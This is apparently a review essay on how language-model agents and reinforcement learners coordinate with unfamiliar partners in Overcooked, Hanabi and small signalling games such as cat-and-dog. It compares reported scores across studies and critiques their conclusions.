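| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.5 / 137.5 | 72.6 / 178.8 | 300.3 / 217.1 | 180 / 200 |
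| Coordination Ring | 59.0 / 70.0 | 126.4 / 129.8 | 160.0 / 160.6 | 160 / 140 |
| Forced Coordination | 20.5 / 31.0 | 58.9 / 76.9 | – | 120 / 80 |
| Counter Circuit | 38.0 / 44.0 | 69.5 / 57.6 | 107.4 / 106.6 | 140 / 100 |

GPT-4-turbo beat the imitation agent in every case, and beat the learner trained with that agent in nine of the ten. But each GPT-4-turbo score comes from a single game, and three of those nine leads are smaller than the 20 points earned for one soup. HSP beat GPT-4-turbo by six soups in the first seat of Asymmetric Advantages but by less than one soup in the second. In the other two kitchens where both were tested, their scores differed by less than two soups, with each ahead in some cases.

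Agashe and colleagues conclude that language agents are robust to unfamiliar partners, "unlike RL methods". The Overcooked results don't support this contrast. The cross-play table contains no ordinary self-play learner, which is the kind of agent known to fail with strangers. Both reinforcement learners in it had prepared for partners unlike themselves, and HSP did at least as well as the language agent overall. (The study did test an ordinary self-play learner with strangers in Hanabi.)

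GPT-4-turbo also lost points when its partner was the proxy instead of a copy of itself. Its return fell from 260 to an average of 190 in Asymmetric Advantages, and from 180 to 100 in Forced Coordination. The proxy's weak play may well explain these losses, but it would then also explain some of the self-play learners' losses. GPT-4-turbo was the only language model in the proxy test. GPT-3.5-turbo, in the same scaffold, never averaged more than 67 points in any kitchen, even with a copy of itself.

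The ready-made actions gave GPT-4-turbo an advantage, but they can't be the whole reason it did well. Carroll and colleagues had built a planning program that also chose among actions such as "get an onion" and used precomputed routes. It scored higher than the self-play learners when each played with a copy of itself, but it did badly with the proxy in both kitchens where they tested it. Its plans relied on the partner taking the most efficient path, and the proxy was much slower.

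### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

HSP prepares a learner for partners who care about something other than the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need with a kitchen where onions are nearby and tomatoes are farther away. A soup of three onions or three tomatoes earns points, but a mixed soup earns nothing. All the partners in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook onion soup because it is faster. The agent trained with them put onions into the pot even when a human was making tomato soup, and ruined the soup.

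HSP gives each training partner a hidden reward of the form

R_w = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … ,

where each φ records an event, such as picking up a dish or putting a tomato in a pot, and each weight w is chosen at random. A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes, for example, will keep fetching them. The partner learns to maximise R_w while a second agent, playing alongside it, learns to maximise the real score. Yu and colleagues trained 36 such partners, kept the 18 that differed most, and added 18 partners trained for the real score. The final agent then learned to play with all 36. It has a memory of the game so far, so it can work out during play what its partner wants.

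Yu and colleagues proved that for any policy that depends only on the current state, some hidden reward makes that policy a best response. Hidden rewards can therefore, in principle, reproduce any person who doesn't adapt, but in practice the method covers only preferences that can be expressed with the developer's list of events.

The preparation made a large difference with some partners. When a hand-written program kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the HSP agent earned 277.9 points, while three other population methods earned between 15.6 and 23.3. Sixty people, divided among five kitchens, also played with the agents. They preferred the HSP agent when they could play however they liked. When told to score as high as possible, they did about equally well with every agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but clearly better with HSP in Counter Circuit.

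Yu and colleagues also warn that the human proxies cover only a narrow part of what people do in the game. A good score with the proxies is therefore weak evidence that an agent would cope with the variety of real players.

### Language agents that predict their partner

The scaffold for GPT-4-turbo had no separate step for inferring the partner's intentions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) included one in *ProAgent*. At each decision, the language model analyses the scene, predicts what its teammate will do next and chooses a skill, such as filling a dish with soup. A checking module tests whether the skill is possible and, if not, prompts the model to work out why and plan again. A path-finding program then carries out the chosen skill. Afterwards, the scaffold compares the prediction with what the teammate did, and either replaces a wrong prediction in the memory or marks it as wrong.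 ProAgent therefore adjusts to its partner only through in-context adaptation.

*ProAgent* includes the comparison that *LLM-Coordination* lacks. Zhang and colleagues paired six types of agent with one another, including an ordinary self-play learner, and ran five games for each pairing. The table shows each agent's average return with the other five types, from the first and second seats.

| Kitchen | Self-play learner | ProAgent |
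|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 168.5 / 172.8 | 197.3 / 194.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 183.3 / 177.8 | 228.7 / 229.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 122.0 / 133.3 | 175.3 / 183.0 |
| Forced Coordination | 6.7 / 30.2 | 49.7 / 31.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 64.7 / 60.7 | 126.3 / 128.5 |

This is better evidence that a language agent can cope with strangers where a self-play learner can't. Neither agent played with its own type, so the two faced slightly different partners. This probably helped the self-play learner, which played with ProAgent. In the second seat of Forced Coordination, however, ProAgent barely beat the self-play learner and scored half as much as a simple population method.

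It's less clear how much of ProAgent's success comes from understanding its teammates. In Cramped Room it earned 204 points with the full method, 184 when it didn't predict the teammate's intentions, and 100 when it also skipped the analysis and chose a skill directly. Predicting the teammate's intentions therefore added one soup, while analyzing the scene added about four. The path-finding code also helped, without using language. When the model had no clear goal, the code moved the agent at random, which Zhang and colleagues say helped break deadlocks caused by the other agents' conventions.

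DTPAgent, from Jing, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, presented at a conference in May 2026, uses language models to simulate the future instead of asking one what to do. One copy of a small model, usually the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, predicts the partner's next action. Another predicts how the kitchen will change and what reward will follow. Both receive examples from the game so far. For each action a it could take now, DTPAgent simulates ten continuations to the end of the game, choosing its own later actions at random, and calculates

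Q(s, a) = the highest value, over the ten simulations, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ,

where s is the current state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the predicted rewards, and γ gives less weight to later ones. It takes the action with the highest Q, sees what really happens, and adds this to its stock of examples. As the examples accumulate, its predictions should come to fit the particular partner. Using the highest return instead of the average makes the estimate optimistic, because it counts on the partner doing whatever suits the plan best.

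With human proxies, the model predicted the partner's next action correctly 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the kitchen. Random guesses were right about 17% of the time, and copying the partner's action from the most similar past situation was right 14% to 24% of the time. Replacing the partner model with random guesses also lowered the team's returns considerably, which shows more directly than the ProAgent experiment that modelling the partner helps. The method needs a lot of computation, since every real step requires ten simulated games for each possible action.

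### The choice of trained baseline

Jing and colleagues report that DTPAgent generally beat five trained methods when paired with human proxies, and Zhang and colleagues report that ProAgent beat the same five in four of the five kitchens. Neither study included HSP, which matters because Yu and colleagues had shown that careful training greatly improves the older methods too. The table gives returns with human proxies, averaged over both seats, in the three kitchens that Yu and colleagues' study shares with the language-agent studies.

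| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained agent before Yu and colleagues | 113 | 100 | 55 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, retrained by Yu and colleagues | 243 | 161 | 94 |
| HSP | 259 | 160 | 107 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 190 | 150 | 120 |
| DTPAgent with Qwen2.5 | 213 | 115 | 118 |

Both language agents beat the best earlier result in every kitchen. But the retrained Fictitious Co-Play agent beats them in two of the three, even though its method is older than HSP. The figures come from three papers, which may differ in details such as the game version, so small differences mean little, but whether the language agents win clearly depends on the baseline they are compared with.

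The trained agents needed a separate training run for each kitchen, while the language agents needed none. This advantage is shrinking. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that the agent from November 2026 that trained with many partners in many kitchens also beat earlier trained methods when paired with human proxies in the original five kitchens. The study did not test language agents. The language models in these comparisons are also old or small, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would play.

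### A language model that classifies its teammate

Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, used the language model only to choose which trained learner should play. They trained five types of teammate, such as one that likes to fill pots and one that likes to pick up plates, and a reinforcement learner to partner each type. For the first 20 steps of a game, the agent uses the learner trained for the default type. Code summarises what the teammate did, for example how long it stood near the plates, and GPT-5 compares the summary with descriptions of the five types and picks one. The learner trained for that type plays the remaining 380 steps.

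GPT-5 did poorly when given only the descriptions. It identified the teammate 66% of the time in Cramped Room, 39% in Asymmetric Advantages and 35% in Coordination Ring, compared with 20% for guessing. When the prompt also included the five most similar labelled examples from earlier games, its accuracy rose to 92%, 77% and 96%. Most of the useful knowledge therefore came from records of these particular teammates, not from what the model had learned from human text.

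Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, did nearly as well with the same features. It was right 96%, 69% and 81% of the time, and led to higher returns than GPT-5 with examples in two of the three kitchens. In Coordination Ring, GPT-5 had the higher return, 146.4 to 140.0, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. The test was easier than playing with a real stranger, because every teammate belonged to one of five types for which the agent already had a trained partner.

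### How much coordination the kitchens require

A self-play learner can fail with a stranger because the two follow different conventions, or because the stranger leads it into situations it did not encounter in training. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation was unlikely to be the main one, but allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score.

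*OvercookedV2* illustrates the difference with a variant of the cat-and-dog game from the work on Off-Belief Learning. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Bob can tell which animal it is from whether the number is odd or even, whichever button she presses. They need no convention, yet a Bob trained by self-play fails with a new Alice who presses other buttons, because he has never seen those bulbs light up. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random never fails.

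The researchers then tested this explanation in Overcooked. They trained ten self-play learners for each kitchen, paired them with one another, and saved every tenth state of the resulting games. Each learner then continued training with its own copy, starting its games from these saved states. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training. The table compares these learners with ordinary ones.

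| Kitchen | Ordinary, with own copy | Ordinary, with other seeds | Varied starts, with own copy | Varied starts, with other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play learners lost almost no score when paired with a separately trained partner. HSP's largest lead over GPT-4-turbo came in one of these kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages, so it may reflect more efficient cooking rather than better coordination. In the other three kitchens, training from varied starting states recovered much of the lost score, even though no two learners ever trained together. The researchers conclude that the original Overcooked isn't a suitable test of zero-shot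 coordination.

That conclusion is a little too strong for Coordination Ring, where the gap only shrank from 118 points to 71. The saved states also came from games between the same learners that later met in the test, so the learners had indirect experience of one another. But the results suggest another reason language agents cope well in these kitchens. A language agent can easily understand a text description of an onion on an unusual counter, and path-finding code can guide it there from anywhere. A trained network that has never seen an onion there may stop working altogether. Handling such situations is useful, but it doesn't require knowing what a partner means or expects.

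*OvercookedV2* therefore adds kitchens where the players have to communicate. In one, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and delivering a wrong dish loses points. That cook can press a button that shows both players the recipe, for a small penalty, or use a private code such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter. Self-play learners used private codes. They averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with learners from other seeds. Varied starting states raised the average with other seeds only to −17, while Fictitious Co-Play averaged 46. Other kitchens have no button, and the cooks have to form a code during the game by seeing which deliveries earn points. No method averaged more than 23 points with other seeds in those kitchens. *LLM-Coordination*, *ProAgent*, DTPAgent's developers and *RECOLLAB* all used only the original kitchens, so their results don't show whether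 a language agent could agree on a code with a stranger.

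## Hanabi: scores with familiar and unfamiliar teammates

Both cooks can see everything in the original Overcooked kitchens, so a language agent can do well without working out what its partner knows. In Hanabi, the score depends heavily on how players interpret each other's moves. Self-play learners' scores also drop far more with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi than in Overcooked. SAD's average score fell from 23.97 to 2.52 when its partner came from another training run.

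### GPT-4-turbo and SAD with the same partners

Agashe and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo and SAD with the same two unfamiliar partners, both trained with Off-Belief Learning. The level 1 partner takes hints literally, while the level 4 partner also uses some conventions. Each pair played three games, and every pair used the same random seeds.

| Agent and partner | Score | Change from self-play | Share of self-play score |
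|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with its copy | 23.66 ± 0.54 | – | – |
| SAD with level 1 | 11.33 ± 4.00 | −12.33 | 48% |
| SAD with level 4 | 8.00 ± 0.47 | −15.66 | 34% |
| GPT-4-turbo with its copy | 13.66 ± 0.27 | – | – |
| GPT-4-turbo with level 1 | 15.00 ± 2.94 | +1.34 | 110% |
| GPT-4-turbo with level 4 | 12.00 ± 0.94 | −1.66 | 88% |

SAD's score fell by at least half with either unfamiliar partner, while GPT-4-turbo's hardly changed. Comparing proportional losses favors GPT-4-turbo because its score with familiar teammates was much lower, but it also scored about four points more than SAD with each unfamiliar partner.

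Three games are very few, though. The ± figures appear to be standard errors. They can't be standard deviations, because three whole-number scores that average 13.66 have a standard deviation of at least 0.47. If so, GPT-4-turbo's lead over SAD with the level 1 partner is 3.67 points with a standard error of about 5, which could easily be luck. Its lead with the level 4 partner is 4.00 points with a standard error of about 1, which is more convincing. The apparent gain of 1.34 points with the level 1 partner is compatible with a real loss of four points.

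Agashe and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-turbo did not get worse with a new partner, but they compare the pair's score only with GPT-4-turbo's own self-play score. In Hu and colleagues' tests, level 4 agents averaged 24.10 points with their own copies, about twice the 12.00 they earned with GPT-4-turbo. The pair scored less than either agent scores with itself. The gap between the mean of the two self-play scores and the cross-play score is 6.9 points for GPT-4-turbo and the level 4 agent, and 15.9 points for SAD and the same agent. With the level 1 agent, the gaps are 2.3 and 11.0 points. These unfamiliar partners therefore affected GPT-4-turbo much less than SAD, but they did affect it.

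These partners were also unusually easy to play with. SAD earned more than four times as many points with the level 1 agent as SAD agents from different runs had earned with one another. A level 1 agent also suits GPT-4-turbo's scaffold particularly well. On each turn, the prompt lists the next playable card for each stack and the colours and ranks that each card could still have, given the hints so far. A level 1 agent's hints carry only their literal meaning, so the game software has already worked out that meaning before the language model reads the prompt.

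Both GPT-4-turbo and SAD scored about three points less with the level 4 agent than with the level 1 agent, even though level 4 agents play better. One possible reason is that GPT-4-turbo, like SAD, missed some of the level 4 agent's conventions. GPT-4-turbo had little chance to learn them during play, because the memory in its scaffold lists only its own past moves. The level 1 scores are too uncertain to settle this.

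### Checking moves and interpreting the partner

GPT-4-turbo needed two additions to its scaffold to reach 13 points. After the model chooses a move, a verification step asks it whether the move follows the rules and whether it would end the game immediately. If the answer is no, the scaffold rejects the move. Before the model chooses, a theory-of-mind step asks it to explain the partner's last move and suggest the most useful hint to give in return. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know and intend.)

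| Scaffold, with a copy of GPT-4-turbo | Average score | Games that ended with all lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 4.33 | All |
| Verification only | 10.33 | None |
| Verification and theory of mind | 13.33 | None |

Verification added six points and the theory-of-mind step added three, so two-thirds of the improvement came from catching blunders, which requires no understanding of the partner. Agashe and colleagues ran this comparison only in self-play, so it doesn't show whether interpreting the partner's moves helps with a stranger, who may give hints for different reasons. The scores also show that a team kept its points after losing all its lives, even though the prompt included the official rule that such a team scores zero.

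The other language models scored lower, even with both steps. GPT-4o averaged 8.33 points, GPT-3.5-turbo 1.33 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, 0.33. A separate multiple-choice test by Agashe and colleagues, using situations from Hanabi, Overcooked and two other games, suggests why. GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of questions about the state of the game correctly, but no model chose the best next move for the team more than 40% of the time.

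### Seventeen language models with copies of themselves

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of 17 language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model played ten games at each team size from two to five players, using the same ten decks. Each team consisted of separate copies of one model, and teams that lost all their lives kept their points.

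The researchers used three scaffolds, called Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft. Watson gives the model the visible cards, the discard pile, the remaining tokens and lives, and what each player has learned directly from hints. Sherlock adds a list of what every card could still be, advice on Hanabi strategy, and an instruction to calculate probabilities before choosing a move. In Mycroft, the model has to keep track of the game on its own. It writes down its estimate of what each player knows, rates every legal move and explains its choice, and these notes become part of its next prompt.

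Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 with Watson, while other models scored below 10. The best averages with Sherlock were about 15 to 18 points. Grok-3-mini, a small reasoning model from xAI, had the highest scores with three players (18.0) and four players (17.4). Specialised agents that search through possible moves score above 23 when playing with copies of themselves, and experienced human players score about 18 to 23.

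Extra help in the prompt raised some models' scores and lowered others. Sherlock raised the scores of Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 2.7 points, but it raised those of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, by just 0.6. It lowered the scores of all but one of the non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning models could follow a simple rule such as "always play the safe move" but often got confused when they had to calculate probabilities. When Ramesh and colleagues removed the list of possible cards from another benchmark's prompt, Grok-3-mini's average over ten games with one deck rose slightly, from 14.5 to 15.4, so it had apparently made little use of the list.

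Keeping track of the game was harder still. From Sherlock to Mycroft, scores fell by 1.2 points for o3, one of OpenAI's larger reasoning models, by 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and by about 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the difference between these models in Hanabi therefore comes from how well they keep track of the game, which matters as much with a familiar partner as with a stranger.

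The same model can score very differently in different studies. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, averaged 14.2 points in two-player games with Watson but scored only 6 in an earlier benchmark. Ramesh and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because the earlier study did not report how many games it ran or which decks it used.

### One stronger player in a weaker team

Ramesh and colleagues tested cross-play by putting one Grok-3-mini in a team with o4-mini as every other player, all using Mycroft. Averaged over team sizes of two to five players, teams of Grok-3-mini alone had scored 14.9 and teams of o4-mini alone 11.3. The mixed teams scored roughly 13.0, about 1.7 points more than the o4-mini teams.

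We can compare this with what we would expect if the players' conventions did not clash. Suppose each seat contributes to the score in proportion to the skill of the model that fills it. Then

mixed score = w × 14.9 + (1 − w) × 11.3 − c,

where w is Grok-3-mini's share of the seats and c is the number of points the team loses because its members misunderstand one another. The share is 1/2 with two players and falls to 1/5 with five, for an average of 0.32. With c = 0 the formula gives 12.5. The actual score was slightly higher, so there is no sign of a loss from misunderstanding. For two SAD agents from different training runs, the same calculation gives a c of more than 21 points. The formula is crude, since one careless player can lose all the team's lives, but the contrast is large.

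Ramesh and colleagues call this "preliminary evidence" that language models differ from traditional reinforcement learners in cross-play. The caution is appropriate because they tested only one pair of models in one scaffold, and never put a single o4-mini into a larger team of Grok-3-minis. In their conference slides, however, they drop this qualification and say that language models are robust to different players. GPT-4-turbo and the level 4 agent may be a counterexample, since they scored lower together than either did in self-play.

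### Shared conventions or literal play

A score between the two self-play scores has at least two possible explanations. One is that Grok-3-mini and o4-mini share conventions. Both were trained on human text, so both might interpret a hint roughly as an experienced human player would. This explanation would support the idea that training on human text prepares language agents to play with strangers.

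The other explanation is that neither model relies much on conventions. If both models mostly give hints that are useful at face value, and play a card when they know it is safe, they have little to misunderstand, whoever their partner is. A stronger player would then improve the team by making fewer mistakes, and the mixed team would score between the two single-model teams.

The language models could have reached their scores in this test through literal play, without any conventions. Level 1 Off-Belief agents, which use no conventions, averaged 20.92 in two-player games, well above the language models. The models' styles of play also differed, even with the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, while Grok-3-mini avoided losing lives throughout. With Watson, o4-mini discarded only when the team had run out of hints, but with Sherlock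 it discarded more often. These differences don't rule out shared conventions about hints, but they show that similar training text doesn't make the models play alike.

An agent can have conventions and still score low. For example, it may interpret hints as human players do but miscount the cards. We therefore need to see how the same agent scores with partners who use human conventions.

### Human proxies for Hanabi

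Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built such partners in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. The players followed the H-Group conventions, a large documented collection of techniques that players combine in different ways.

The researchers first trained networks to predict what a person would do next. These imitation agents were fragile. In three-player games with their own copies, they lost all their lives about 71% of the time. The researchers therefore continued training them by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. The quantity to minimise was

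L(π) = (1 − λ) × L_RL(π) + λ × D(π_human, π),

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the agent learns to score more. D measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from those of the original imitation agent, π_human. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions a of π_human(a) × log(π_human(a) / π(a)), and it is zero when the two agents behave identically. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

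This produced two human proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games. The three-player proxies lost all their lives in only 0.27% of games with copies of themselves. The two-player proxies scored an average of 22.55 and 22.97 with copies of themselves, close to the human average of 23.09 in the data.

The proxies also stayed fairly close to human play. In two-player games they predicted the human's exact move 63% of the time, a few percentage points less often than the imitation agents. They gave hints about as often as people did. In one game that the researchers analysed, the proxies followed the H-Group conventions on 88% of moves. The penalty was essential to keeping them close to human play. In a separate experiment, an agent that started from an imitation agent and trained without the penalty learned to play well with a copy of itself, but it predicted only 33% of human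 moves and did badly with the imitation agent. The researchers had not yet tested the proxies in games with people.

To keep developers from training against the proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 of the human games and kept the proxies on their own server. A developer registers an agent in advance and gets 1,000 test games for each team size. Teams that lose all their lives score zero, a stricter scoring rule than Agashe and colleagues or Ramesh and colleagues used.

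### Trained agents and DeepSeek-R1 with the proxies

The table shows the challenge's initial results. The agents that used human data had 1,000 games for each team size. A "best response to imitation" is a learner trained with an imitation agent as its partner, as in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study.

| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
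|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to imitation | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Imitation, then self-play with penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
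| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Human proxies with one another | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than the ordinary self-play learner. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions to its prompt nearly doubled its score but still left it slightly behind. This ranking is the opposite of the result with GPT-4-turbo and SAD, and it comes from a larger test of 100 games for DeepSeek-R1 and 1,000 for each trained agent. A median of zero means DeepSeek-R1 lost all its lives in at least half its games.

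Differences between the two studies could explain the reversal. GPT-4-turbo's scaffold rejected moves that would end the game, and its teams kept their points even if they lost all their lives. Dizdarević and colleagues used much simpler prompts, without the verification step that had raised GPT-4-turbo's score by six points. The results depend so much on scaffolds and scoring rules that neither study is enough to tell whether language agents in general play better with strangers than self-play learners do.

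DeepSeek-R1 did much better with three players than with two, and its three-player mean was the highest of any agent apart from the human proxies. Its lead over the best trained agent was only 0.59 points, which is probably within chance variation for 100 games. The researchers also had no three-player version of the Off-Belief agent, the strongest with two players. Some three-player teams contained two proxies, so the agent under test made only a third of the moves, but this can't fully explain the improvement because most of the trained agents did worse with three players.

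The results also show that an agent can be good at predicting people's moves without being able to play well with them. The agent trained only by imitation was the most accurate of the agents limited to the released games at predicting human moves in two-player games, yet it averaged 2.12 with the proxies. The Off-Belief agent, which had never seen a human game, predicted human moves less accurately but averaged 21.04. Like the imitation agent, a language model that has read every guide to Hanabi could have plenty of relevant knowledge but make too many mistakes to use it.

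Results with people are consistent with this. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two kinds of agent trained with human data in single games with people of varied skill. Overall, the agents did better than human experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The experts did better than the agents when their partners were also experts, although there were few games in each group. We would expect this pattern from shared conventions, which help most when both players know them well.

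### Pairings that would separate the explanations

Dizdarević and colleagues ran a check on their human proxies that could also work for language agents. They took two weak agents in the three-player game. An imitation agent scored 7.19 with copies of itself. The other agent, which started as the same imitation agent but then trained without the penalty and moved away from human play, scored 3.99. When each joined two human proxies, the imitation agent's team scored 18.92 and the other agent's team only 6.93. The imitation agent had apparently learned the conventions but couldn't play well enough to benefit from them without stronger teammates.

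The same check would show whether Grok-3-mini or o4-mini uses human conventions. One copy of the model would play with two human proxies, and another would play with two partners of similar strength that use no conventions, such as three-player versions of the level 1 Off-Belief agent. An agent that relies on human conventions should score higher with the proxies, which interpret its hints by those conventions, while a literal player should score higher with the Off-Belief agents, because the proxies would infer more from its hints than they literally convey. Existing studies don't allow this comparison, because GPT-4-turbo played only with Off-Belief agents and DeepSeek-R1 only with proxies, under different scoring rules.

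Giving DeepSeek-R1 a description of the H-Group conventions raised its score by 4.5 points in two-player games. This suggests that the model wasn't already using the conventions fully, since the description should otherwise have made little difference, though it may also have helped simply as strategy advice. In three-player games, the description added only 0.24 points. The model may have known enough already, or it may have relied on its teammates.

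Stronger language models would allow a simpler test. If two different models each averaged well above 21 in two-player games with their own copies, they would probably not be playing purely literally, since the best grounded policy found by Off-Belief Learning scores about 21. If the two models then played together, a score close to their self-play scores would be good evidence that they share conventions, while a sharp drop would mean that language models can develop incompatible conventions too. The language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier and were too weak for this test, but developers have since released much stronger ones.

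## Small signalling games in which no convention exists

A low score in Hanabi can come from a misread hint, a miscounted card or a careless discard, and it is hard to tell which. Hayler and colleagues therefore tested language agents in games small enough to analyse by hand, many taken from research on zero-shot coordination. Each game isolates one difficulty, such as sending a signal whose meaning nobody has agreed on, or deciding who goes first. The scaffolds are minimal, and the prompts state that the aim is to score well in cross-play. The prompt for agents that write programs also warns that policies often fail because they adopt incompatible conventions.

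### Cat and Dog

The main test is the cat-and-dog game that Hu and colleagues devised for Off-Belief Learning. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and a wall hides it from Bob. Each player makes one move, unless Alice ends the game first.

| Player | Move | Points for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | +1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
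| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Name the right animal | +10 |
| Bob | Name the wrong animal | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | +0.5 |

If Alice removes the wall, Bob can't go wrong and the team earns 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose instead that she signals with the light, and that Bob guesses and reads the light as she meant it with probability p. The team's expected score is

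10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which beats the safe 5 only when p is above 0.75. If half of all strangers take a lit bulb to mean cat and the other half take it to mean dog, p is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average. Alice should use the light only if she thinks that more than three quarters of the partners she might meet would read it her way.

Bob can accept more risk, because Alice has already moved and declining earns him only half a point. He should guess when 20p − 10 is more than 0.5, which means p is above 0.525. If Bob has no idea what the light means, he should decline, and Alice would have done better to end the game herself.

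Reinforcement learners that see only unlabelled options cannot get p above 0.5 with a stranger. For language agents, p depends on what they learned from text. If nearly every model took a lit bulb to mean cat, signalling would be the right choice. The game therefore tests whether models interpret the light the same way and, if they don't, whether they realise it.

Most models failed on both counts. When Hayler and colleagues paired different models for ten games each, the teams scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a lit bulb for cat, so it coordinated with its own copy but not with other models. In one game, as Alice, it wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either reading, but then reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat, and tried for the full 10 points. GPT-5.2, as Bob, concluded that the natural reading was dog because a light is an active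 warning, and it never considered declining to guess.

The researchers also asked each model for the same move 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and the smaller Ministral 14B turned the light on whichever animal they were shown, so the light told Bob nothing. This is probably because each request starts afresh, so a model can use "on" to mean cat in one request and dog in another. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 over 100 games with a copy of itself, and 53% of those games ended at zero or below, about what random guessing by Bob would produce. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time and averaged 4.50 with its copy.

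Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best policy for playing with strangers. As Alice, they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob, they declined to guess when the light was their only information.

In another version, the prompt described the partner as an identical copy of the model. This should help a model with a consistent idea of the natural convention, because two copies could then earn 10. GPT-5.2 cut its safe choices from about 75% to about 5%, but it turned the light on for both animals, so the light carried no information and guessing would earn zero on average. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall only about half the time, down from more than 95%. These models acted as if they had a settled convention, although they did not have one.

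### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Hayler and colleagues also tested three newer models from 2026 as Alice, at different levels of reasoning effort. These are the shares of cases in which each model removed the wall:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

In the remaining cases they signalled with the light. More reasoning made a large difference to Claude Opus 5 but little to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe move far less often than the older GPT-5.2, while Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its private code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 points as Alice with every partner, so it must have removed the wall each time.

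The average score of GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often imagined a shared convention and assumed its partner would follow it. Hayler and colleagues report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 have standard errors of about 1, so they show no clear trend. Some reasoning does seem necessary, since Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think both played much worse when the researchers switched it off.

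How often a model removes the wall doesn't measure how well it scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's signals would be a good choice if more than three quarters of its partners understood them, but the study doesn't report its scores with partners. Other recent models provide some evidence about scores. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games in each combination of seats, and teams of two different models averaged 2.9 points. They would have earned 5 by always removing the wall.

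### Text agents and code agents in nine games

The agents described so far are text agents, which choose each move when it comes up. Code agents read the rules once and write a program that plays both seats. To test them with strangers, Hayler and colleagues had one program play one seat and a different program play the other. Five models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) wrote programs for nine games.

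| Game | Task | Both seats from one program | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal or remove the wall | 9.75 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Ten rounds of a similar game, with levers instead of animals | 96.3 | 25.5 |
| The same with permuted signals | Alice presses buttons without seeing which signal Bob gets | 73.4 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a hidden card through a move; one best code | 9.48 | 6.48 |
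| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | −184.6 | −146.9 |
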